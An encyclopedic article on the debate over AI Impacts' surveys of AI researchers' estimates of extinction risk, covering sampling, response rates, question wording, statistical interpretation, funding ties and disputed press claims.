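# Disputes over surveys of machine learning researchers' estimates of extinction risk from AI

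## The surveys and the questions they asked

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who publish research on artificial intelligence (AI) about the future of AI. Respondents estimate when machines will match humans at various tasks, whether the outcome will be good or bad, and how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer to the question about catastrophe has stayed near 5%.

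Journalists have often quoted the surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists The New York Times, The Economist and Vox among the outlets that cited that wave. Critics argue that the 5% figure depends on who chose to take part, how the questions were worded and how people handle small probabilities. Most of this dispute is about what AI researchers think, and even a perfect survey would establish only that, not how large the risk is. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 waves, that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

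### Who ran the surveys and whom they invited

Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, and its staff then turned to the risks of AI. As of October 2023, AI Impacts was based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Academics at Yale and Oxford helped run the 2016 survey, and academics at Bonn and Oxford joined the later work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a large programme on AI risk, helped pay for all three waves.

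The surveyors compiled lists of researchers who had published in leading venues and e-mailed each of them, so they knew how many people had the chance to answer. If they had posted an open link on social media instead, they could not have known how many people saw the survey and did not answer it.

For their 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML. Both are conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and much of the field publishes its peer-reviewed work at such conferences. The researchers promised to pay people for completing the survey, which took about 12 minutes. They left its content and goals out of the invitation so that people with strong views would have no special reason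 to open the survey.

The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers who published at the same two conferences in 2021. Another research team was running its own survey, so the two teams divided the names.

For 2023 the team expanded the survey to six venues by adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. It collected about 21,800 names and found e-mail addresses for 92% of them. Before the main mailing, the team tested whether payment would increase the response rate by offering $50 to one pilot group of about 1,000 people and nothing to another of the same size. The paid group sent substantially more replies. The team then offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid pilot group, and sent at least four reminders. The e-mails described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but they included links to the earlier surveys and some of the organisers' names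 and affiliations, so recipients could find out more.

| Wave | Dates | Venues | Invited | Responded | Response rate | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | NIPS, ICML (2015 authors) | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (half of 2021 authors) | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR (2022 authors) | 20,066, of which 18,459 addresses worked | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

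The 2016 row is based on the paper by Grace and colleagues on that survey. The other two rows are based on the 2025 journal paper by Grace and colleagues, except for the number of people invited in 2022, which comes from AI Impacts. The October 2023 dates include the advance notices. The survey itself opened on 11 October for the pilot groups and on 15 October for everyone else.

### Response rates and missing answers

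A response rate is the share of invited people who took part, but there is more than one way to count who was invited and who took part. In 2023, Grace and colleagues counted 3,270 people who opened the survey, 2,778 who answered at least one question and 2,650 who finished. The published rate of 15% is the 2,778 divided by the number of addresses that worked. Dividing the number who finished by all the addresses gives 13%. The choice matters more for 2022, because only 536 of the 738 respondents finished. That year, 17% of those invited took part, and between 12% and 13% finished.

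The 800 beekeepers who did not reply are an example of unit non-response, in which an invited person does not take the survey at all. In item non-response, a person takes the survey but does not answer a particular question. Suppose the association asks about winter losses on the last page, and 40 of the 200 respondents close the window before they reach it. The association then has answers about losses from 160 people, or 16% of its members, although the survey's response rate is still 20%.

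Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who didn't reply to a survey would have answered differently, on average, from those who did. A low response rate doesn't cause this bias by itself. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 beekeepers to estimate their chance of losing a colony. The 500 who lost one last winter say 30% and the other 500 say 10%, so the true average is 20%. If 100 people from each group reply, the survey average is still 20%, even though 800 people are missing. If the loss has made people more willing to reply, so that 150 of those who lost a colony respond and only 50 of the others do, the survey average is 25%.

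The error in the survey's average equals the share of people who did not answer, multiplied by the gap between the average among those who answered and the average among those who did not. In the lopsided case, the 800 members who did not answer have an average of 18.75%, so the error is 0.8 × (25 − 18.75), or 5 percentage points. A surveyor always knows the share who did not answer but cannot observe their average. A response rate of 15% therefore allows for a large bias without showing that there is any, and arguments about bias have to rely on indirect evidence about the people who did not answer.

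### What HLMI means

Most of the questions about the long-run future use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is said to exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were also told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, not what people adopt. By this definition, HLMI could exist in a laboratory while nearly everyone still had a job.

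Grace and colleagues deliberately set a high bar with this definition. They adapted it from an earlier expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose definition only required a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The adapted version requires machines to do every task better than people and at lower cost. The definition in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* matches the one that respondents read in 2022 and 2023.

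### Why each person saw only some of the questions

Each respondent received a random selection of the questions, which kept the survey to about a quarter of an hour. In 2023, a respondent estimated dates for 4 tasks out of a list of 39. Most respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, while a smaller group estimated when machines could do every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they decided how many people would get each question based on its importance and how much a larger sample would add. As a result, the number of answers to any one question can be far below the total number of respondents.

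Random assignment also lets the surveyors test their wording for framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by changes in wording that should not matter. Suppose the beekeepers' association asks half of its respondents for the chance that a colony will die this winter, and their average answer is 20%. It asks the other half for the chance that a colony will survive, and their average answer is 90%, which implies a 10% chance of death. Because the wording was assigned at random, the two groups should hold similar beliefs, so a gap too large to be luck must come from the wording.

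The AI surveys have shown effects of this kind from the start. In *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts compared two ways of asking when HLMI would arrive. Some respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and their median was 40 years. Others gave the probability that HLMI would exist in 40 years. Their median was 30%, but it should have been about 50% if wording made no difference.

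### The impact question

The best-known figure comes from a question that every respondent was due to receive in 2022 and 2023. Respondents were to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and indicate how positive or negative they expected its overall impact on humanity to be "in the long run" by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The outcomes were "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

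Respondents had to assume that HLMI would arrive, even if they thought it never would, so the 5% is a probability given HLMI, not the probability that HLMI arrives and the outcome is extremely bad. The question also has no deadline, so a respondent may be thinking of the year 2050 or the year 3000. Extinction is only an example of an extremely bad outcome. Permanent dictatorship might also count, as might a collapse from which people slowly recover, and respondents had to decide for themselves where "on balance bad" ended and "extremely bad" began.

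In 2023 this was also the only question that respondents could not skip, and everyone who saw it answered it. Of the 2,778 people who took part, 2,704 answered it, so the other 74 must have left the survey before reaching it.

### The three extinction questions

In 2022, AI Impacts added two questions that asked more directly what people had in mind when they chose "extremely bad". The 2023 survey had three such questions. All of them ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differ in the cause and in the time allowed.

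The general version covers any way "future AI advances" could cause that outcome, including people deliberately using AI to build a weapon that kills everybody. The loss-of-control version limits the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", which would exclude a weapon that worked as its makers intended. The 100-year version, introduced in 2023, is the general version with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

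None of these questions tells respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. In that respect they come closer than the impact question does to an all-in estimate of the risk. On the other hand, all of them fold disempowerment in with extinction. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have permanently lost any say over their fate could count as a yes, so nobody should read the answers as estimates of extinction alone. (None of the four questions, in fact, isolates extinction.)

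The general version includes every catastrophe covered by the loss-of-control version or the version limited to the next 100 years. A consistent person who saw all three should therefore give the general version a probability at least as high as either of the others. However, no respondent saw all three. In 2023 the software gave each participant one version, and about half of the answers were to the general one. In 2022 only a minority of respondents received any extinction question.

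### What respondents answered in 2023

The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares in the last column come from the journal paper by Grace and colleagues.

| Question in 2023 | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact question, "extremely bad" | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction, general version | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
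| Extinction, loss-of-control version | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction, 100-year version | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The headline results are a median of 5% on the impact question, medians of 5% or 10% on the extinction questions, and between 38% and 51% of respondents giving 10% or more, depending on the question. Grace and colleagues describe this last group inconsistently in the journal paper. In the abstract they write "at least" a 10% chance, but in one passage on the extinction questions they write "greater than 10%". The abstract must be right, because if 51% of respondents had gone above 10% on the loss-of-control version, the median could not have been 10%.

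The same results show how a median can exaggerate a small difference. The median for the loss-of-control version is twice that for the general version, which looks like a large gap and also runs against the logical order. But 47% of respondents gave 10% or more on the general version, and 51% did on the loss-of-control version. If another four in every hundred respondents had answered 10% instead of 5% on the general version, its median would have doubled too. When so many people choose round numbers, the median stays at one of them until enough answers change to move it to another.

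The gap between the medians and the means comes instead from some respondents' very high answers, because the mean depends on how high those answers were. On the general extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. To see the effect, suppose five people answered 0, 2, 5, 10 and 83%. The median would be 5% and the mean 20%. If the highest answer fell to 13%, the mean would drop to 6% and the median would not change.

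Neither the median nor the mean is the one correct summary. The median is the middle respondent's answer, and a few extreme or careless answers barely change it. The mean reflects how high the worried respondents' estimates are, which may be what a reader wants to know, but a careless answer of 90 percent also raises it.

The impact question required each respondent's five percentages to add up to 100. From extremely good to extremely bad, the mean answers were 23, 29, 21, 18 and 9, which also add up to 100, but the medians were 10, 25, 20, 15 and 5, which add up to only 75. Each median is the middle answer for one outcome and may come from a different respondent, so the five medians together are not a typical respondent's forecast. Quoting only the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes also leaves out the more hopeful part of the answer. In the same survey, Grace and colleagues found that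 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

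## What the surveyors claim and what their critics claim

Grace and her co-authors put less weight on the 5% figure than the headlines do. Their main conclusion is that most AI researchers, including many optimists, see a real chance of catastrophe. In the preprint, the team calls a probability of 5% or more "nontrivial", and 57.8% of respondents gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome. In the journal paper, the team adds that the concern extends well beyond a few famous researchers and is "widely held within the AI research community".

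Some critics think the alarm found in the surveys results from the choice of questions and respondents. Others accept that respondents meant their answers, but doubt that the answers are much evidence about the danger.

### The surveyors' case

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote to answer critics of the survey's methods, gives the fullest version of the argument. She says people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about it wiping out humanity. If that were true, the public would have a strong reason to relax. The survey answers show that it is false, even if the researchers' estimates of the risk are inaccurate. Similarly, if a town council believed that no engineer had any doubts about the local dam, a poll in which half of the engineers put the chance of a collapse at 5% or more would show that the council was wrong about the engineers' views, even if all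 their estimates were wrong.

The 2023 survey refutes the claim that "nobody is worried", even if its sample is unrepresentative. More than 1,000 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If none of the researchers who didn't respond shared their concern, these respondents would still make up between 5 and 6% of everyone contacted at a working address. To establish that most researchers are worried, however, Grace and her co-authors need the people who answered to resemble those who didn't.

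In their preprint, the surveyors also infer from the respondents' disagreement that no strong evidence has convinced everyone in the field that catastrophe is certain or that it is implausible. If it had, the answers would cluster at one end of the scale. The inference is sound but limited, because answers would also vary widely if respondents had never looked at the evidence.

Grace's other main argument is that a government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is betting on the size of the benefits and harms, whether or not anyone writes down a number. She agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model would be better than a guess. Without one, she would often prefer the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision. The preprint puts this more bluntly, saying that "educated guesses are what we must all rely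 on". The matching passage in the journal paper omits that sentence but keeps the claim that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make such guesses.

Grace wants readers to treat the answers as rough estimates, and she thinks the right response is often urgent, dedicated analysis of the problems they point to. She and her co-authors don't ask anyone to act on the 5% figure itself. They want policymakers to weigh the answers alongside other evidence, such as trends in computer hardware, economic analysis and the views of forecasting specialists.

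Grace names several serious limits of the surveys. Predictions shift with the wording of the question, and they vary so widely that the typical individual answer must be fairly inaccurate, although the group's combined judgment could still be good. It is also unclear what outcomes respondents had in mind. Some wrote in risks other than extinction, and Grace has the impression that AI researchers often voice more concern about other issues. Literal extinction may therefore account for only a small part of the probability they gave. Non-response bias is also hard to eliminate, but Grace suggests the team could measure it better by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing what difference that made.

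Grace says these limits don't undermine her finding about concern over "extinction or similar". But in their January 2024 headlines, news outlets dropped "or similar" and reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

### The case that the surveys produce the alarm

For the article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a *Scientific American* reporter interviewed three researchers whom the surveyors had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objects that many come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". (An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and "doomer" is a mocking name for people who think AI is likely to cause one.) In particular, some require respondents to assume that HLMI will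 exist, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Dietterich argues that almost any set of answers to such questions could support an alarming conclusion.

A reader who forgets that the question assumes HLMI will exist may overstate the risk that respondents see. A researcher might think that HLMI has a 40% chance of ever existing and that, if it does, the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 5%. This researcher's overall estimate of such an outcome from HLMI is 2%, but the survey records 5%.

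Dietterich's "almost any" is a little too strong. If most respondents had entered 0%, Grace would have had to report that the field saw no danger, and the survey would have supported the belief she set out to test. But only a narrow range of results would have been reassuring, since newspapers could still have reported a median of 1% as a one-in-a-hundred chance of human extinction.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part and later regretted it. He complains of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no account of how it would happen. The questions do not specify what the hypothetical AI can do or when. He considers this vagueness dangerous because he thinks people use it to distract from more mundane problems that are already urgent.

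Much of this criticism describes the questions accurately. Even the loss-of-control version does not explain how people would lose control. The surveyors wanted an overall probability, and a question about one mechanism would have left out the others. As a result, two people who both answer 5% may have entirely different scenarios in mind.

The smokescreen charge applies more to the news coverage than to the questionnaire. In 2023, about half of the respondents rated eleven worrying scenarios, and 86% of those respondents thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. According to AI Impacts, they reached the questions about everyday risks before the survey had mentioned extinction. Grace told the magazine that the world should have "at least one survey" on whether researchers take existential risk seriously, without neglecting everything else, and that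 the various concerns together are a reason for care. Even so, a surveyor who has seen the press coverage of earlier waves can guess that journalists will report the extinction estimate.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that the 2023 survey left out FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI that she regards as the top venues for that work. People who published only at those conferences never got an invitation, so this problem is separate from non-response.

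The omission probably had little effect on the median. If the team had added 1,000 such authors to its list of about 20,000, and they had replied at the usual rate and all answered 0%, the share of answers at 5% or above on the impact question would have fallen from 58% to 55%, and the median would have stayed at 5%. Mitchell's point is stronger as an objection about authority, because the survey asked about the social consequences of AI but left out many of the people who study them professionally.

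Mitchell herself received an invitation and didn't respond, because she generally ignores e-mails from strangers who want her to do more work. She suspects that people with less e-mail, or with a strong wish to make themselves heard, reply more often. That would favour junior researchers, and the results might contain less wisdom as a result. The reason she gives for staying away has nothing to do with extinction, so the absence of people like her biases the result only if busy, senior researchers also see the risk differently. (Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers on extremely bad outcomes.)

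Critics of the earlier waves complained that too few people had answered to represent the field, and the team expanded the survey from two venues to six partly in response. Concern about who answers came up again when Grace summarized the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post on the online forum of effective altruism. This movement tries to use resources where they do the most good and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. In the comments, a user called lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey.

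Grace replied that the invitation had not revealed the topic in that much detail. She also asked where lilly's impression of the field came from and why it should be less biased than a survey. The impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, and lilly did not claim that it should persuade anyone else. Those conversations are weaker evidence than 2,778 survey answers, but that does not make the survey representative.

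In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for a probability at all, so a larger sample would not answer their objection. They work in science and technology studies at University College London. In their view, AI Impacts treated its respondents as people with privileged access to the knowledge that a forecast requires. They argue that this "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing" reveals very little about how diverse or uncertain researchers' opinions are and rules out other ideas of what counts as a risk. They define a risk as a possible threat to anything that people value, including livelihoods, markets and democracies as well as lives.

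This draws on an idea that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called the certainty trough. People who work directly on a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed, because they know its problems first-hand. If that holds for AI, researchers' uncertainty is among the most valuable things a survey could record, and asking for a single number encourages them to hide it.

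The London team asked researchers to write down the one thing about AI that most worried them, and only about 3% named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the value of such answers lies in what they reveal about how the people closest to the technology see its risks today, "not in their predictive power".

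The complaint that a probability hides diversity of opinion is only partly fair. Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers and made disagreement one of their main findings, while news headlines reported only the median. But a researcher who believes that no meaningful number exists could not say so on the impact question. Respondents could not skip that question, so such a researcher had to invent percentages or leave the survey.

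Grace considers the London survey weaker than her own in most respects that matter. O'Donovan and colleagues concede that the people who chose to answer it are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

### The case that sincere answers say little about the risk

Paul Christiano, who started AI Impacts with Grace, defended the survey against lilly in the same discussion. He did not think a difference in who responded could be large enough to overturn the results, but he saw a bigger difficulty in interpreting them. He reads the answers as showing that typical machine learning researchers, much like the general public, have not thought very seriously about the effects of AI and intuitively find a range of bad outcomes plausible. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest.

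Christiano still thinks the survey is worth doing, as long as readers bear this in mind. Even someone who distrusts the sample can compare answers to different questions, for example to learn which risks researchers take more seriously, or can track how opinion changes from year to year.

Dietterich starts from a similar position but judges the surveys more harshly. He doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer, and points out that nobody asks them to justify their predictions. An analyst studying the risk of a dam failing breaks the disaster into steps, estimates the chance of each and gives reasons. Other people can then look for mistakes, which they can't do with a bare answer of 5%. Dietterich wants funders to pay for research that assesses each risk and benefit of AI in this way. Grace also wants dedicated analysis, so they differ mainly over whether researchers'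 guesses deserve any weight until it exists.

Joshua Blake, another commenter on the forum, thought the survey was about as good as anyone could reasonably expect, but was unsure how far people should defer to AI researchers. People who see promise in AI are more likely to make a career of it, so the researchers are not a neutral panel. It is unclear which way this biases their answers, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may see more to hope for and more to fear. Blake also guessed that many answers of 5% meant something like "small chance, don't know".

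Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They call the accuracy of the combined forecast an open question, and note that in other settings the average of many poor predictions has been fairly accurate. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, because their errors partly cancel out. It doesn't remove an error they all share, however many people are polled. AI researchers may well share influences that push their estimates in the same direction. By October 2023 they had seen the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI, although the median was already 5% before these events.

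If researchers' guesses contain almost no information about the risk, as this sceptical view holds, then low guesses are no more informative than high ones. A median of 0% would not have been reassuring, and neither is the fact that only a small share of researchers name extinction as their greatest worry. Grace's argument against the belief that nobody is worried works fully only against people who found that belief reassuring because they counted researchers' opinions as evidence.

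### Funding and ties to effective altruism

Some researchers told Scientific American that the effective altruism movement may have influenced how the survey frames its questions about existential risk. AI Impacts has received funds from organisations that promote effective altruism, including Effective Altruism Funds. O'Donovan and colleagues also mention that the organisation behind the surveys focuses on existential risk.

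The surveyors disclose much of this themselves. In the journal paper, they name the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder alongside Open Philanthropy. They thank many people for help, including Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, and Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the organisation behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. These acknowledgements are evidence that the surveyors had contact with these people, but not that these people controlled the work, and the same list includes the election forecaster Nate Silver.

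Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the effective altruism movement's campaigns on AI, makes the broadest version of the charge. In *2023*, her Techdirt review of what she calls a year of AI panic, she reports that the movement's organisations have spent half a billion dollars on the field of existential risk from AI since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, and some from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She writes that none of it went to nearer concerns such as jobs, fairness or privacy. She told Scientific American that more and more people were reconsidering whether the movement should set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation. Her total gives a sense of the funding behind concern about extinction, but it does not show that anyone slanted a survey question, and her essay does not discuss the AI Impacts surveys.

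At its crudest, the charge is that the surveyors adjust their work to please their funders. Grace agrees that it is reasonable to ask about funding, but says money for this kind of research has been easy to find, so she has little to gain from flattering anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey also goes to respondents, to attract people who would not otherwise reply. She thinks it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please the donor. She admits that a team that only wanted to look unbiased could also pay respondents, and her only answer is her own observation that her team doesn't think about its funders much.

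Checks that do not depend on her word are better evidence. The team registered its plans for the 2023 survey and the analysis in advance, and it published the questions and anonymised answers. It has also kept most questions nearly identical since 2016, which leaves little room to adjust the wording to get a result that a donor would like.

A more serious version of the charge is that, without any dishonesty, people who already worry about extinction may choose to ask about it, and donors who share the worry may choose to fund them. Saying that money is easy to find does not answer this charge, because these donors don't need to apply pressure. When Scientific American asked her about this, Grace said that a complaint about the team being effective altruists was "probably hard to head off". She pointed out that she had written what she considers one of the best pieces on the counterarguments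 to AI driving humanity extinct. She also said that she does not know what all her colleagues believe about the risk, and that opinions at AI Impacts are more varied than people think.

Her essay is some evidence of fair-mindedness, but it can't show that the survey's questions are the right ones. Anyone can read those questions, though, and an experiment with different wordings can reveal whether one of them pushes people towards high answers, regardless of who paid for the survey. A surveyor's motives are a good reason to run that experiment, but they can't replace its result. The same applies to the critics' motives. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should stop speculating about future risks and work on those that already concern the public, and their open question gave respondents every chance to mention such risks, but this doesn't justify discarding their data.

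The ties could also bias the sample if people who recognise the names in the invitation decide on that basis whether to reply. In 2022 Grace tested different logos and affiliations, using various combinations of Oxford University, the Future of Humanity Institute (a centre at Oxford that studied threats to humanity's long-term future), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, or none of them. The response rate was 8 to 9% for every logo version before reminders, which roughly doubled the final rate. Rates varied more between affiliations, but in no pattern she could explain. Oxford did especially well, and Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly.

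Grace says that this was not a careful experiment. She sent out very small batches, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and concentrated on whatever seemed to work. Even a careful version would not have shown whether the invitation affected the survey's results, because she reports how many people replied, not what they answered. If one logo attracts ten worried researchers and puts off ten sceptical ones, the response rate stays the same but the average answer rises.

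Lilly, who is immersed in effective altruism and admitted to wanting to believe the results, still refused to change their mind much on the basis of a survey with a 15% response rate. Lilly had cited similar surveys before, and said that such citations may serve "a useful rhetorical function" because few readers check them. Christiano replied that citing work one does not regard as evidence is dishonest.

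### Where the views part

The dispute involves four disagreements, and settling one would not settle the others. A survey with a representative sample could still use leading questions, and even if the questions were neutral, the respondents might know little about the subject. Three of the disagreements are about what researchers think, and the fourth, about respondents' knowledge, concerns how large the risk is.

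| Disagreement | What the surveyors hold | What critics hold | Evidence that could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Respondents resemble the field closely enough for the main result to stand | Worried or junior people may reply more often, and the team left out the main ethics venues | Comparisons between people who responded and people who did not |
| How the surveyors asked | Differently worded questions about catastrophe give similar medians | Assuming HLMI and asking for a probability invite alarm and exclude other views of risk | Experiments with wording, and questions that people answer in their own words |
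| What the numbers mean | An answer of 5% expresses real concern about extinction or something similar | It may mean "a small chance, I don't know", or refer to outcomes well short of extinction | Studies of how people use round numbers and small probabilities |
| What respondents know | AI researchers are among the people best placed to make an educated guess | They know how to build AI, and few of them have analysed its long-run dangers | Researchers' past predictions, and comparisons with skilled forecasters |

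## How many people answered the extinction questions

In late 2022, people began claiming, based on that year's AI Impacts survey, that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Critics replied that only 4% of the people surveyed had answered the relevant question. The claim does overstate what the survey found, but the 4% figure is poor evidence of that, because the people counted as not answering include people whom the survey software never showed the question.

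### Who said "half of AI researchers"

In the Warp News article *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin (2023) named three people who had helped to spread the claim. Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who used to work at Google, made it the main argument of a popular talk. His website gave humans' inability to control AI as the cause of extinction. Max Tegmark repeated a shorter version that omitted this cause in Time magazine. In The New York Times, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote of "over 700 top academics".

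Harris's wording matches the loss-of-control version of the extinction question, which had a median of 10% in 2022. Tegmark's matches the general version, which had a median of 5%, so fewer than half of the people who answered it gave 10% or more. Both men left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and both should have written "respondents" instead of "AI researchers". Harari's number is close to 738, the number of people who answered any part of the survey, but only 162 of them answered the loss-of-control version. Respondents needed only to have published at one of two conferences to be invited, which does not make someone a top academic.

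Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, published her own fact-check of the claim, and Sundin recommends it. An accurate version of the claim would be that about half of the 162 respondents who answered a question about losing control of AI put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more.

The "about half" claim also has a broader basis. In 2022, 559 people answered the impact question, and 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Sundin notes that 110 of them gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while only 50 gave an extremely bad outcome that much. His complaint about selective quotation is fair, but it doesn't change the 48% figure.

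### How 4,271 invitations led to 162 answers

Of the 738 researchers who responded in 2022, 162 answered the loss-of-control version, and by Sundin's count 81 of the 162 gave a probability of 10% or more. He got his 4% by dividing 162 by the 4,271 or so people invited. (The true count was probably slightly above 81. With 162 answers, the median lies halfway between the 81st and the 82nd. If 81 people had answered below 10%, the median would very likely have been below 10% as well, but AI Impacts published a median of 10%.)

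Sundin's calculation counts everyone who didn't answer the question as having declined to, including people who were never asked it. Suppose a beekeepers' association invites 1,000 members to take a survey and 200 reply. To keep the survey short, the software picks 50 of the 200 at random and asks them about pesticides, and all 50 answer. By Sundin's method, the pesticide question has a response rate of 5%, although everyone who was asked it answered. If the association had tried two wordings on 25 people each, the rate for each wording would have been 2.5%, even if all 50 had still answered.

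His method would give an even lower figure for 2023. That year 661 people answered the loss-of-control version, or 3.6% of the 18,459 with working addresses, even though nearly everyone who began the survey finished it.

Sundin also divides 162 by the 738 respondents and calls the result, 22%, low. But few of the other 576 people can have seen the question and skipped it. Another 149 answered the general version instead, and 202 of the 738 left the survey before the end. In 2023, at least 90% of the people who saw any of the ordinary questions answered it. If that was also true in 2022, no more than about 345 people saw either extinction question. In that case, at least 190 of the 536 people who finished the survey never saw one.

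A better response rate for the extinction questions would be the share of invited people who would have answered one if shown it, which is roughly the 12% to 13% who finished the survey. This is still low enough to raise the question of whether the researchers who didn't finish think differently, but it is about three times Sundin's figure.

### What a small random sample costs

The software picks respondents at random, so worried and unworried people are equally likely to receive the question. Over many such draws, the average answer would match what it would have been if every respondent had been asked. In a single draw the two can differ by chance, and the difference tends to be larger when the sample is smaller.

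In the 2022 survey, AI Impacts departed slightly from this procedure. It gave people who had taken its 2016 survey, or a similar survey in 2019, the same questions as before, to compare their answers over time. Those questions had originally been assigned at random too, so people's views should not have affected which questions they received.

Statisticians express the effect of chance as a margin of error. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In about 95 of every 100 random samples, the true share will be within this margin of the result. For 81 people out of 162, *p* is 0.5, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/162), or 7.7 percentage points. Among researchers who would respond to such surveys, the share answering 10% or more was therefore probably between 42% and 58%.

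If all 738 respondents had answered the question, the margin would have been 3.6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample has to be four times as large to halve it. The 2023 survey came close to that. Of the 661 people who answered the loss-of-control version, 51% gave a probability of 10% or more, with a margin of 3.8 points. The small sample in 2022 had produced nearly the same result.

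The small samples made it hard to compare the two versions in 2022. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report a mean answer of 20.5% on the loss-of-control version and 15.7% on the general one. This 4.8-point gap could be due to chance, since the margin of error on a gap between groups of this size is about 5.4 points. When AI Impacts first published the difference in medians, it said noise might explain it.

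A margin of error covers only random sampling error. It does not include any bias from people ignoring the invitation or quitting partway through, and a larger sample would not remove that bias.

### People who left before the end

Whether someone quits a survey partway through may depend on their opinions, so drop-out can bias the results in a way that random assignment cannot. The counts below come from the journal paper by Grace and colleagues, and the percentages are shares of the people who answered at least one question.

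| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered at least one question | 738 | 2,778 |
| Answered the impact question | 559 (76%) | 2,704 (97%) |
| Answered the general extinction version | 149 | 1,321 |
| Answered the loss-of-control version | 162 | 661 |
| Answered the 100-year version | not asked | 655 |
| Answered any extinction version | 311 (42%) | 2,637 (95%) |
| Finished the survey | 536 (73%) | 2,650 (95%) |

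In 2023, few respondents dropped out or skipped questions. Only 13 fewer people answered an extinction question than finished the survey. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace argues that readers who see 655 answers to the 100-year version may not realise that the other respondents received a very similar question. She also combines the three versions. Since the general version includes every catastrophe covered by the other two, she infers that the median respondent puts the overall chance at 5% or more, a conclusion based on thousands of people rather than a few hundred.

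Grace then asks how far drop-out could have skewed the median in the worst case. Suppose 100 people start the survey and the 5 least concerned leave. The true median is near the 50th answer, counting up from the lowest. Since the lowest 5 are missing, that answer is about the 45th of the remaining 95, or roughly the 47.5th percentile of the published results. If the least concerned 5% of those who stay also skip the extinction question, about 10 people are missing, and the true median is about the 40th of the remaining 90 answers, near the 45th percentile. Grace checked the first percentile for the impact question and the second for the extinction questions in the 2023 data, and found that the answer at each was still 5%.

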